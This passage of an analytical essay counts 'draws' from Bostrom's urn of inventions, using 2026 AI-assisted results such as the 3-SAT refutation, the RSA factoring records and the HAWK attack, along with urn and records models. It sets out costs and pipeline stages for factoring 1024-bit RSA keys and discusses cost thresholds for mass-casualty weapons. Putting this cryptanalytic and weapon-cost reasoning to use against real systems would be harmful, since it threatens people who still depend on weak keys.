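In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently made the same discovery in theoretical computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether all the conditions in a list can be satisfied at once. Each condition names three true-or-false variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has the required value. Trying every combination of values for *n* variables takes 2^*n* steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time, at least 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* above zero.

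The theorist Lance Fortnow recounts what happened in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI announced an algorithm whose running time is, apart from smaller factors, 2 raised to a multiple of *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no constant *c* can work and the hypothesis is false. A stronger version that implies the original is therefore false too. Anthropic then released its own refutation. By October 28, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof.

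According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input, writing 14 million tokens (word fragments). Anthropic describes the two companies' discoveries as independent and concurrent. If so, removing either company would probably have delayed the refutation by a few weeks at most.

The number of draws in this episode depends on the unit:

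| What counts as one draw | Draws by October 28 |
|---|---|
| A paper | At least 4 |
| An independent discovery of the result | 2 |
| A distinct method | 1 to 4, depending on how different two methods must be |
| A refuted hypothesis | 2, the original and the strong version |
| A new practical ability | 0 |

The zero reflects how little the faster algorithm would help in practice. The shrinking fraction falls so slowly that it is still about 0.97 for a formula with a million variables, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the unknown constant. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, from the paper's own settings, that even the better of the algorithm's two versions only tries every combination on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large. Programs that solve such problems in practice use conflict-driven clause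 learning, and Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat it.

Whether this method counts as an invention depends on what "working" means. The method is correct for every formula, which is enough for a mathematician, but it is no use to somebody with a formula to solve. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes an odder case from the end of November, when Anthropic announced an algorithm that could break a little-used encryption scheme if run on a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe. If methods like these count as inventions, some inventions carry practically no direct hazard, however alarming they sound.

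A new proof of a known theorem adds no new fact, but it can be a new method, and it may be the one that people learn from. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours in 1985 checking every step of a proof by Johan Håstad without grasping the idea behind it. He understood it years later, while working with Sophie Laplante on a different proof of the same result. A simpler proof of an abstract theorem is a convenience, but a simpler route to a known weapon could be the more dangerous discovery, since "easy nukes" differ from real ones in being simpler to make. A count that treated every simplification as a duplicate would leave out easy nukes.

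### Draws that are not independent

Near-simultaneous discoveries became common in 2026, and some were less independent than Bell's and Gray's. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that two papers proving the same result about unclonable encryption arrived at a preprint server on the same day in July. Unclonable encryption uses quantum physics to stop anyone from copying a coded message into two usable versions. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, wrote one paper, and the professors Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai wrote the other. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same open question at a talk in Berkeley earlier that month, and both teams gave it to the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan checked and redirected the model every two hours, while Ananth and Sahai used a system that makes a model propose solutions and criticize them.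 Both papers credit the model with the central ideas.

This kind of duplication can be worse than random. Suppose ten teams each have an even chance of solving a problem. If their chances are independent, at least one team will almost certainly succeed, and on average five will. If all ten use the same model, and they either all succeed or all fail, then five still succeed on average, but the chance of any solution is only one half, so the expected number of distinct inventions is about half as large. Real teams fall in between, since they prompt and check their models differently.

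In other cases, one discovery may have influenced the other. 张 (2026), in *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes two disputes. In one, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked for a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Buckmaster posted a short version of a solution on September 7, and OpenAI announced the next day that its agents had solved the problem. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model could have been trained on material that he and Alpöge had typed into the company's tools. OpenAI denied it and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before publication.

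The other dispute is about a family of bacterial enzymes. Anthropic announced on September 23 that Claude had discovered a system of reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) that sit beside repeated stretches of DNA. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen, then said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). 张 adds that the team had been studying related enzymes since 2022, but that Rodríguez Mestre had no proof that Anthropic used the team's unpublished results. Anthropic said it did not train Claude on user conversations, and that Claude's own contribution was to recognize the enzymes as part of a larger system.

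If the model did learn from its users, these are single discoveries that appeared twice, and counting each as two acts would overstate how much searching took place. Either way, the enzymes are a natural system, like CRISPR, and not yet an invention. Biologists noticed CRISPR's repeated DNA in 1987 but did not turn the system into a gene-editing tool until 2012.

### AI's effect on the number of inventions

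The best evidence that AI has increased the number of discoveries comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on October 6, 2026, that solve 372 major open problems. The model solved under 10 percent of the problems that OpenAI gave it, so it must have attempted more than 3,700. Counting manuscripts instead of solved problems therefore roughly doubles the total, and counting attempts multiplies it by more than ten.

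Fortnow judged that theoretical computer science had made more progress in a day than in the previous three decades. Even spread over the whole of 2026, that would put the field's AI multiplier above 30. This multiplier measures progress rather than inventions, because most theorems are not methods or devices. Of the results that Fortnow singles out, a faster way to multiply matrices fits the definition of an invention. A proof of the unique games conjecture does not, because the conjecture is about how hard certain problems are to solve approximately. Nor does the proof that VP differs from VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI published within hours of each other in November. Quanta Magazine explains that this proof shows there is no fast method for computing a quantity called the permanent of a matrix.

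OpenAI calls its manuscripts a kind of raw research data in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the announcement that included the 3-SAT algorithm. It says it has asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of the manuscripts, so even OpenAI doesn't treat them as finished discoveries.

Devices and materials may well respond less to AI than theorems do. Agrawal and colleagues divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing them, and they model a scientist's productivity as the product of four factors, one for each stage. They think AI has so far shown the most promise at the design stage. If productivity is strictly a product, making the design stage five times as productive makes the whole process five times as productive. But if the laboratory can test only a fixed number of designs a week, additional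 designs mostly wait in a queue. Agrawal and colleagues warn about such bottlenecks, including clinical trials. Mathematics largely avoids the testing bottleneck, because a computer can check a formal proof without building anything.

That may explain why economists' expectations have held up better in some fields than in others. In a 2024 forecast that Agrawal and colleagues quote, Daron Acemoglu left out AI's effect on the process of science because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years. In mathematics they took two years, but he could still turn out to be right about physical inventions.

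In May 2025, MIT asked for the withdrawal of a paper that had appeared to provide a direct measurement. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student in economics, had posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* in November 2024. The paper described an AI tool that a large American company had supposedly introduced to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product prototypes. Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists, praised the work. When MIT asked for the withdrawal, it announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. Toner-Rodgers was by then no longer at the university.

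The loss was serious because the paper seemed to contain exactly the evidence required for the urn argument. It reported AI multipliers of 1.44 in materials, 1.39 in patents and 1.17 in prototypes, all from the same laboratory and with a control group. The reported effect shrank as the unit came closer to a finished product, a plausible pattern that probably helped people to believe it. Without trustworthy data, the figures are not even weak evidence for the pattern, and anything that rests on them has to be dropped too. MIT's announcement leaves the effect on a working industrial laboratory unmeasured by this study, but it does not show that the true effect is small.

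Patents cannot fill the gap yet. Offices normally publish applications 18 months after inventors first file them, so in early December 2026 outsiders still could not read most of what had been filed since June 2025. The total number of filings becomes public sooner, but a rise could mean only that language models have made applications easier to write. Patents may also understate AI's contribution. An American appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be named as an inventor, which gives a company that wants a patent a good reason to describe its AI as a tool.

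## Counting capabilities

The strict form of the vulnerable world hypothesis is about capabilities, not papers or inventions. This fits the definition of a black ball, because a technology can destroy a civilization only through what somebody does with it. Some inventions, such as the new 3-SAT algorithm, give nobody a new practical ability.

### What opens each type of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts civilizational vulnerabilities into four types. They differ in whether one discovery would be enough to produce them.

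In a Type-1 vulnerability, some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want destruction whatever the consequences, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, will very probably cause devastation. "Easy nukes" is the standard example, and he varies it to find where vulnerability begins. If anybody could make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would clearly be vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, it might not be, because most cities would probably escape. But if the same team could in the same time make a germ that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

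How many people must have a capability before it becomes a black ball depends on the harm per attack. Suppose, for illustration, that one capable person in a million would attack. If *N* people have the capability, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*, which is 0.1 percent for a thousand people and 63 percent for a million. One attacker with the germ is enough to devastate civilization, so the germ becomes a black ball by the time about a million people can make it. If each bomb destroys one city, devastating civilization takes hundreds of attackers, and therefore hundreds of millions of people who can build a bomb.

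A single discovery could create a Type-1 vulnerability, as it does in the story of the glass and the battery. A fall in cost could also create one. If the equipment needed to make the germ dropped from $10 million to $10,000, far more people could make it, even if nobody had learned anything new about germs. The danger could also come from combining a cheap machine with knowledge already in print. Bostrom's suggestion would help in that case. He proposes letting a few closely monitored firms sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that members of the public cannot buy their own machines.

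A Type-2a vulnerability exists when powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s, neither superpower could gain much by striking first, because enough of the other's nuclear weapons, especially those on submarines, would probably survive. He imagines instead that submarines are easy to track, that a nuclear explosion destroys other nuclear weapons over a wider radius, and that missile launches are very hard to detect. One of these changes alone might not have made a first strike safe. Submarine tracking, for instance, would not have removed the threat from the mobile launchers that the Soviet Union deployed in 1985. This type therefore seems to require a combination of capabilities, although the combination can be described as the single capability to destroy a rival's arsenal before the rival can retaliate.

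Even that description leaves out part of Type 2a. Bostrom also imagines a manufacturing or energy technology that makes physical resources more valuable, so that conquest becomes profitable again. Such a technology might make nuclear war more likely without making anyone better at fighting one, so a list of military capabilities would not include it.

Type 2b involves a great many actors who each do a little damage, none of whom needs the ability to devastate civilization alone. Bostrom's example is a worse version of global warming, in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is and the temperature rises by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. He adds that fossil fuels could have been cheaper and more plentiful, and clean energy more expensive. Most of the harm here comes from cheapness and wide use, so it would be difficult to pick out the discovery,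 or even the capability, that turned the ball black.

A Type-0 vulnerability is an accident. In 1954, American scientists expected a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. They assumed that only one of the two isotopes in its lithium would contribute to the reaction, but both did, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Bostrom notes that it was lucky they made this mistake rather than one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. A single discovery can be enough for a Type-0 vulnerability. The relevant capability is being able to run the experiment, and only one actor has to run it once, even if nobody wants the result.

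Bostrom's wording reflects these differences. Types 1 and 0 require "some technology", but Types 2a and 2b require "some level of technology", which could not be a single ball in the urn.

### Task, actor, cost and skill

A full description of a capability includes a task, an actor who can do it, and the resources and skill it requires. In Bostrom's slower bomb example, a team of five with moderate skill can make a few-kiloton bomb with a year of work. Changing any of these parts gives a different capability, possibly with a different color.

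It is hard to decide how large a change must be to count as a new capability. RSA, one of the most widely used encryption schemes, provides a long record of one task getting easier. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can factor that product can read messages meant for the key's owner or forge the owner's signature. Longer keys are harder to factor. In 1999, factoring a 512-bit key took hundreds of workstations many months (Shamir and Tromer, *Factoring Large Numbers with the TWIRL Device*). By 2024, it took a few hours of rented computing and cost less than $100 (SandboxAQ, *Surveying public keys used on the Internet*). McPherrin (2026), in *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, describes using a desktop computer at home, for fun, to factor a 512-bit key that the Netscape browser had trusted in 1999 to certify the identity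 of websites.

If a capability is a task that somebody in the world can do for the first time, this history contains one draw, in 1999. If every tenfold fall in cost also counts, it contains several more. For example, if the 1999 computation cost the equivalent of $1 million and the price then fell to $100, there were four tenfold steps, or 13 halvings. A fall from *C*₀ to *C*₁ contains about log(*C*₀/*C*₁)/log *f* steps of size *f*, so choosing a smaller *f* is enough to increase the number of capabilities.

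The step size affects the AI multiplier less than it affects the count. Suppose a task costs $1 million today, and over the next ten years its price will fall tenfold without AI and a hundredfold with it.

| What counts as a new capability | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each tenfold fall in cost | 1 | 2 |
| Each halving of cost | 3 | 6 |
| The price falling below $500,000 | 1 | 1 |
| The price falling below $50,000 | 0 | 1 |

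Evenly spaced steps give a multiplier of 2 at either size. A single threshold can give a multiplier of 1 or make the whole capability attributable to AI, depending on where it is set. A threshold is reasonable if the danger begins at a particular price, but the person counting has to know that price.

Evenly spaced steps also carry uneven risk. When the price of a weapon falls from $10 billion to $1 billion, a few more governments can afford it. When it falls from $10,000 to $1,000, hundreds of millions more people may be able to. For a Type-1 vulnerability, almost all the hazard comes from the steps where the weapon is already cheap, so assigning the same hazard to every step would be badly wrong. Counting only the first actor would be even worse, since the danger comes from everybody who follows. For a Type-0 vulnerability, the first actor matters most, because that actor's experiment may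 be the fatal one.

Skill is even harder to divide into steps, because it has no unit like the dollar. An AI system that guided a student through an expert's procedure might change who can do a task without changing the price of the equipment. Whoever is counting can choose to treat that as one new capability, or as one for each level of education between the expert and the student.

### The factoring records of September 2026

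Starting in 1991, RSA Security published a list of numbers for anyone to try to factor. The public record has been 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that the record factorization took about 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year) on tens of thousands of machines.

The factoring record was broken twice in 16 days in September 2026. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on September 3. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number with Claude on September 19. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) adds that Weis works at Anthropic and used idle GPUs, the chips that also run AI models.

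Lu's method was not new. kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, summarizes Lu's technical account for the Czech site Root.cz. The algorithm was the general number field sieve, and the software was CADO-NFS, the same open-source program that had set the 2020 record. The sieve has three main stages:

1. Choose a polynomial suited to the number. This took 643 GPU-days.
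2. Search for relations, which are numerical coincidences that each carry a little information about the factors. This is the sieving itself. It took 3,813 GPU-days and found 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct.
3. Combine the relations by solving an enormous system of linear equations, with about 656 million rows. This took 467 GPU-days.

Cognition's AI coding agents, called Devin, helped Lu move the heavy stages onto GPUs, tune the settings and organize the computing. The main computation took about two weeks, and Lu valued it at roughly $414,000. Lu estimated that sieving had become about ten times cheaper than with the best previously public methods.

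If sieving had still cost ten times as much, and the other stages the same, factoring RSA-260 would have cost about $3.3 million. Under the standard formula for the sieve's running time, a 1024-bit key, a size people once relied on, is about 80 times as hard to factor. Factoring one would have cost around $260 million at the old price and would cost a little over $30 million at the new one. These figures are crude, since very large computations also run into memory limits. But they suggest that an organization with $100 million to spend gained a capability in September, while one with $10 million or $1 billion did not.

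The price also depends on who runs the computation. A company whose GPUs would otherwise sit idle pays for little besides electricity, so the same computation might cost it a small fraction of the market rate. Ivezic reports that Weis considers 1024-bit keys now vulnerable to many organizations that own data centers full of GPUs. McPherrin, writing between the two records, thought a government or another organization with many computers could break such keys. An intelligence agency may have had this capability for years, in which case the draw happened long before anyone could count it.

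Counted as inventions, the two records come to about zero, or perhaps one if the GPU version of the program is a new method. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on the scheme, describes the year's results as "faster engineering, not a math break". Counted as capabilities, they come to at least one, and the exact number depends on trivial details. The same website lists three challenge numbers that people factored in 2026, with 862, 895 and 896 bits. Factoring the 896-bit number hardly required a different ability from factoring the 895-bit one, but each has its own entry.

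Two records in 16 days, after six years without one, also don't mean that progress was unusually fast. The record rose by 317 bits between 1999 and 2020, or about 15 a year, and by 67 bits between 2020 and September 2026, or about 10 a year, so the AI-assisted records did not bring the field back to its earlier pace. Part of the reason is probably that few people were trying. In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 2020 record, said that RSA-260 should take about three times the resources of the previous record and was "certainly feasible". Records show when somebody used a capability, which can be well after the capability existed.

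They also show very little about how somebody got it. Anybody could confirm Lu's result by division, but Scientific American reported early on that Lu had seemingly used no AI. Lu's technical account, which credits the agents, came six days after the factors.

The attack on the signature scheme HAWK that Anthropic published in July 2026 was almost the opposite case. HAWK was meant to resist quantum computers, and an Anthropic researcher working with the model Claude Mythos Preview found a method that halves its effective key size, so a key that should take 2^128 steps to break would take 2^64. The method was a real invention, but Willison (2026), in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, quotes the company's statement that neither this result nor one against a weakened version of the cipher AES has a practical impact on today's computer systems. Counting inventions therefore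 makes July the more eventful month for codebreaking, while counting capabilities makes it September.

Later results mix the two. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) reports an attack on the plain form of RSA that is not very practical yet but may be within reach of states, so it is a new capability for perhaps a few dozen actors. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, DeepMind's agents worked with cryptographers to find a cheaper way to forge 1024-bit signatures and a cheaper way to factor the keys. The public factoring record was still 896 bits on December 1.

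### Capabilities as records

One way to avoid choosing thresholds is to count a capability whenever somebody does better than anyone has before. The economist Samuel Kortum used a similar idea to explain American patent figures in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). In his model, researchers sample possible production techniques at random, and a breakthrough is a technique that beats the current one. Breakthroughs get harder to find as technology improves, which could explain why patenting stayed roughly constant over four decades while the number of American researchers rose sixfold.

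The simplest version needs only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose that attempts are independent, that they all come from the same distribution of quality, and that no two are equally good. The best of the first *n* attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that attempt number *n* sets a new record is 1/*n*. After *n* attempts, the expected number of records in the next *m* is

1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *m*)

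which is very close to the natural logarithm of (*n* + *m*)/*n*. After 1,000 attempts, 50 more yield about 0.05 expected records, 500 yield 0.41 and 5,000 yield 1.79.

Now suppose that a field with 1,000 attempts behind it makes 50 a year, and that AI raises this to 500.

| Period | Records without AI | Records with AI | AI multiplier in records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.05 | 0.41 | 8.3 |
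| First ten years | 0.41 | 1.79 | 4.4 |
| First hundred years | 1.79 | 3.93 | 2.2 |

The AI multiplier for attempts is 10 throughout. The multiplier for records is smaller from the start, and it shrinks because the additional attempts raise the standard that later ones have to beat. It is 2.6 in the tenth year alone and 1.2 in the hundredth. However long the field continues, ten times as many attempts can add no more than about 2.3 expected records (the natural logarithm of 10), and a thousand times as many can add at most 6.9.

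A steady flow of records therefore requires exponential growth in attempts. A sixfold rise over 40 years is about 4.5 percent a year. If attempts have been growing at that rate for a long time, the cumulative total grows at the same rate, and each line of research produces about 0.045 records a year. This constant rate corresponds to the flat rate of patenting that Kortum set out to explain. A thousand separate lines of research would together produce about 45 records a year, so the small numbers in the table don't mean that new capabilities are rare.

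The number of records depends only on how the attempts rank, but the size of each improvement depends on how their quality is distributed. Jones (2022) proves a theorem that links the best result so far to the number of draws and the shape of the distribution's upper tail. If quality follows a Pareto distribution, where extreme results are fairly common, each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the best result by the same factor, such as 3.2 when the Pareto exponent is 2. If quality follows an exponential distribution, each tenfold increase adds the same amount, so the percentage gains get smaller. The best of 1,000 attempts is then about 6.9 times the average, the best of 10,000 about 9.2 times, and the best of 100,000 about 11.5 times.

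If we count capabilities in percentage steps, such as halvings of cost, AI that multiplies attempts by ten always adds the same number of steps with the Pareto shape, but adds fewer as the field matures with the exponential shape. Jones also points out that new ideas are often combinations of existing ones. Ten ingredients can make 1,023 combinations, and twenty can make more than a million. If the number of attempts grows that fast, even thin-tailed distributions produce exponential growth.

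Random sampling is a poor description of the RSA records. Engineers knew how to factor a larger number, and the question was how much work and money it would take. Lu did not try thousands of methods and keep the best one. AI can increase the quality of attempts as well as their number. If each AI-assisted attempt is five times as likely as an ordinary one to beat the current best, the calculation should count it as five ordinary attempts. The records model fits better where people search among many candidates without knowing which will work, as they do with drugs, catalysts or mutated viruses.

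### When the next record is the dangerous one

Suppose a result is dangerous if only one attempt in a million produces a result that good. For a search among viruses, "good" might mean infectious. Each attempt then has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, no matter how many came before it.

The chance that the next record is dangerous rises as the best result so far improves. Suppose dangerous results are the top millionth of the distribution. If the best result so far is one in a thousand, the next record can fall anywhere in the top thousandth, and the chance that it is dangerous is 0.1 percent. If the best so far is one in 100,000, the chance is 10 percent.

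| Best result so far | Chance that one attempt sets a record | Chance that the next record is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 10% |

In every row, the two percentages multiply to one in a million. Records become more dangerous by the same factor as they become rarer, so the hazard per attempt stays constant.

An analyst who assumed a fixed hazard per record would therefore underestimate how much AI raises the risk. In the field with 1,000 attempts behind it, ten years without AI add 500 attempts and carry a 0.05 percent chance of a dangerous result. Ten years with AI add 5,000 attempts and carry a 0.5 percent chance. The risk is ten times as high, although there are only 4.4 times as many records, because the average record is about 2.3 times as likely to be dangerous. A long series of harmless records would not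 be reassuring either, since each one moves the field closer to the dangerous range.

All this assumes that danger and success lie on the same scale, but they may not. Suppose that one result in a million has a lethal flaw unrelated to how well it performs, and that people use only the record-breaking results. Then only records can do harm, each record has a one-in-a-million chance of being lethal, and AI multiplies the ten-year risk by 4.4 rather than 10. Some Type-0 accidents may work like this. Bostrom expects the risk of accidental devastation to be significant mainly when a technology creates unprecedented conditions, and a physics experiment that repeats earlier collisions at the same energy doesn't create them.

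For a Type-1 weapon, success and danger are much more closely linked, because its makers are looking for the results that make it cheaper or deadlier. The RSA records show the same link on a smaller scale. Hardly anybody protects anything with an 896-bit key, so the record itself threatened nobody. Cryptographers worry about the next few steps towards 1024 bits, which some old systems still use, and then the much longer way to 2048 bits, the usual minimum today. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that breaking a 2048-bit key would be about 35 billion times as hard as the current record.

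## Counting new design spaces

A capability is something people can now do, and a design space is something they can now search. Either can arrive without the other. The design space of nuclear devices opened six years before anyone could destroy a city with one, while the factoring records of September 2026 gave some organizations a new capability without opening a new design space.

A design space cannot destroy a civilization by itself, so a black design space has to be one that contains a black ball that people would by default find and use once they could search the space. The hazard per draw is then the chance that a newly opened space is black.

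In a 1957 study, Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing". Breeders had learned to cross inbred lines of corn to get more productive seed, but a hybrid that did well in one region could do badly in another, so they had to breed new hybrids for each region. A count of design spaces would include only the method, not every hybrid as a count of inventions would.

### The adjacent possible

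The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) explains that such things can arise when existing material changes a little or combines in a new way. Each step brings further things within reach, so the adjacent possible grows as people explore it.

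In Bostrom's tubular urn, some balls are also out of reach until others have been drawn. But all the balls are there from the start, whereas in Kauffman's picture each draw can add new ones.

It is hard to say how long one step is. Tria and colleagues mention that sharing video over the internet was impossible when modems carried 14.4 kilobits per second. On that strict reading, an idea a few years early is out of reach. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) allow a much longer step. They place the Space Shuttle in the adjacent possible of the early twentieth century, when Robert Goddard was trying to invent rocketry, although the shuttle also needed computers that did not exist until decades later. If they are right, Goddard opened one enormous space, whereas on the strict reading he opened a small one and later inventors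 opened many more on the way to the shuttle.

### An urn that adds its own balls

Tria and colleagues turned the adjacent possible into a model, the urn with triggering. Colors in this urn distinguish one idea from another and have nothing to do with danger. Balls also go back in after each draw, because people use ideas more than once. The rules are:

1. Start with *N*₀ balls, each of a different color.
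2. Draw a ball at random and write down its color.
3. Put it back together with ρ more balls of the same color. This is reinforcement, which makes familiar ideas more likely to come up again.
4. If the color has never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls of entirely new colors. This is triggering.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose *t* draws have produced *D* different colors. When each of those colors was first drawn, it added ν + 1 unseen colors to the urn and was no longer unseen itself, so the urn now holds *N*₀ + ν*D* unseen colors. It holds *N*₀ + (ν + 1)*D* + ρ*t* balls in total. The chance that the next draw is a novelty is the number of unseen colors divided by the total number of balls.

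*Dynamics on expanding spaces* (Loreto, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) works out what this implies after many draws. If ν is smaller than ρ, copies of old colors come to make up most of the urn, and the chance of a novelty is close to ν*D*/(ρ*t*). The number of different colors, *D*, then grows as *t* raised to the power ν/ρ. If ν is larger than ρ, *D* grows in proportion to *t*, and a fixed share of draws, (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1), is new. For example, with ν at 5 and ρ at 3, one draw in three is a novelty.

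With ν at 3 and ρ at 5, the exponent is 0.6, so ten times the draws give about four times the novelties. The table compares this with other cases, and its first row is an older urn model by Fred Hoppe, in which new colors keep appearing but never lead to others. The parameter θ sets how often they appear, and the figure in the last column uses θ = 10.

| Urn | Different colors after *t* draws | Growth from 1 million to 10 million draws |
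|---|---|---|
| No triggering (Hoppe) | θ × ln(1 + *t*/θ) | 1.2-fold |
| Triggering weaker than reinforcement, ν/ρ = 0.6 | Proportional to *t*^0.6 | 4.0-fold |
| Triggering equal to reinforcement | Proportional to *t*/log *t* | 8.6-fold |
| Triggering stronger than reinforcement | Proportional to *t* | 10-fold |

The factor of four compares whole histories, so it understates the effect AI would have at first. Suppose a field has a million draws behind it and makes 50,000 a year, and AI raises this to 500,000. With an exponent of 0.6, AI multiplies the number of novelties by 9.3 over the first year, 7.0 over the first ten years and 5.0 over the first hundred. The effect is largest in the first year because the additional draws have hardly made novelties scarcer by then. The formulas also hold only for long histories, and *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties*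 (2025) uses a fuller expression for the early draws.

Nobody has measured the exponent for technology. Loreto and colleagues report 0.45 for words in the books of Project Gutenberg, an online library, and 0.78 for the tags that people attached to web pages on del.icio.us. A tenfold increase in draws would multiply novelties by 2.8 at the lower exponent and by 6 at the higher. Words and tags are easy to produce and need no testing, so these figures are weak evidence about reactors or vaccines.

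Tria and colleagues also found that novelties come in clusters. In records of when people first edited Wikipedia pages and which songs they played on the music site Last.fm, events on related subjects fell much closer together than in a random shuffle. To reproduce this, they sorted the colors into families and made a ball more likely to come out if the previous draw belonged to the same family or had led to it. If dangerous technologies also come in families, a long record without one in old families would be weak evidence about the first years of a new family.

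Another reason the order of draws matters in this urn is that its sequences are not exchangeable in general, according to *Damping effect in innovation processes* (2021). This violates a basic assumption of the rule of succession. A modified urn that adds the same number of balls after every draw, whether or not the color is new, does produce exchangeable sequences.

### New parts and new combinations

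An urn with triggering adds a fixed number of possibilities per novelty. If new ideas come from combining old ones, the possibilities grow much faster. A hundred ideas can make 4,950 pairs, and two hundred can make 19,900.

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) builds a model of economic growth on this observation. In the model, new ideas come from combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station cross-pollinates plants to get better varieties. Because possible pairs soon outnumber what people could examine, Weitzman concluded that growth is limited less by generating ideas than by processing them into usable form. If so, AI that can tell which combinations work would matter far more than AI that merely proposes them, for the same reason that better tests help drug discovery more than additional molecules do.

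Steel and colleagues put no such ceiling on growth. In their model, every group of existing items, whatever its size, has some chance of producing a new item, and larger groups have a smaller chance. In the simplest version a group of *i* items does so at a rate of *P* × α^*i*, where *P* and α are constants. Adding up all the possible groups of *n* items gives a total rate of

*P* × ((1 + α)^*n* − 1)

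which grows exponentially with the number of items. In their example, *P* is 1, α is 0.01 and the process starts with 10 items. The first new item takes 9.6 units of time on average. With 100 items, the next takes only 0.6. After about 242 units, the number of items becomes infinite, and some 195 of those units go by before there are even 100. Steel and colleagues compare this to the history of tools, from perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago to billions of products today.

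If AI raised *P* tenfold from the start, the explosion would come after about 24 units. By then, the original process would have gained only two or three items, so the AI multiplier would be infinite. No real industry reaches that point, and the simulations stopped at 5,000 items, but the model still suggests that one year's multiplier may be a bad guide to the next. Growth can also fail in the model. When Steel and colleagues let items disappear, as harness shops did after the car arrived, three of ten simulated histories died out before they took off.

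Patents allow a rough check on whether inventors mostly find new parts or new combinations. The US patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it novel, drawn from a set of about 161,000. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) tracks these codes from 1790 to 2010. Until about 1870, new codes appeared roughly as fast as patents. After that, the appearance of new codes slowed sharply, while new combinations of codes kept pace with patents. About 60 percent of patents had a combination that no earlier patent had, and this share barely changed in two centuries.

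This 60 percent is unrelated to the exponent of 0.6 in the urn. A constant share means that ten times the patents bring ten times the new combinations. If AI-assisted inventors behaved like those in the record, AI that multiplied patents by 10 would also multiply new combinations by 10, but it might barely increase the number of new parts.

The slowdown in new parts is probably less sharp than it looks. Youn and colleagues count about 150,000 codes by the late nineteenth century, which leaves around 11,000 for everything since, from radio to recombinant DNA. But when examiners create a code, they also apply it to old patents that fit, so a technology they first recognized in 1980 can enter the series in 1880.

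Codes are also a poor way to spot a new design space. Recombinant DNA, a technique for joining pieces of DNA from different sources, was one of the inventions that opened biotechnology. But 20 of the 24 codes on its patent come from a single class, so by that measure it is mostly a narrow combination of related technologies.

### Two dozen technologies since the first farms

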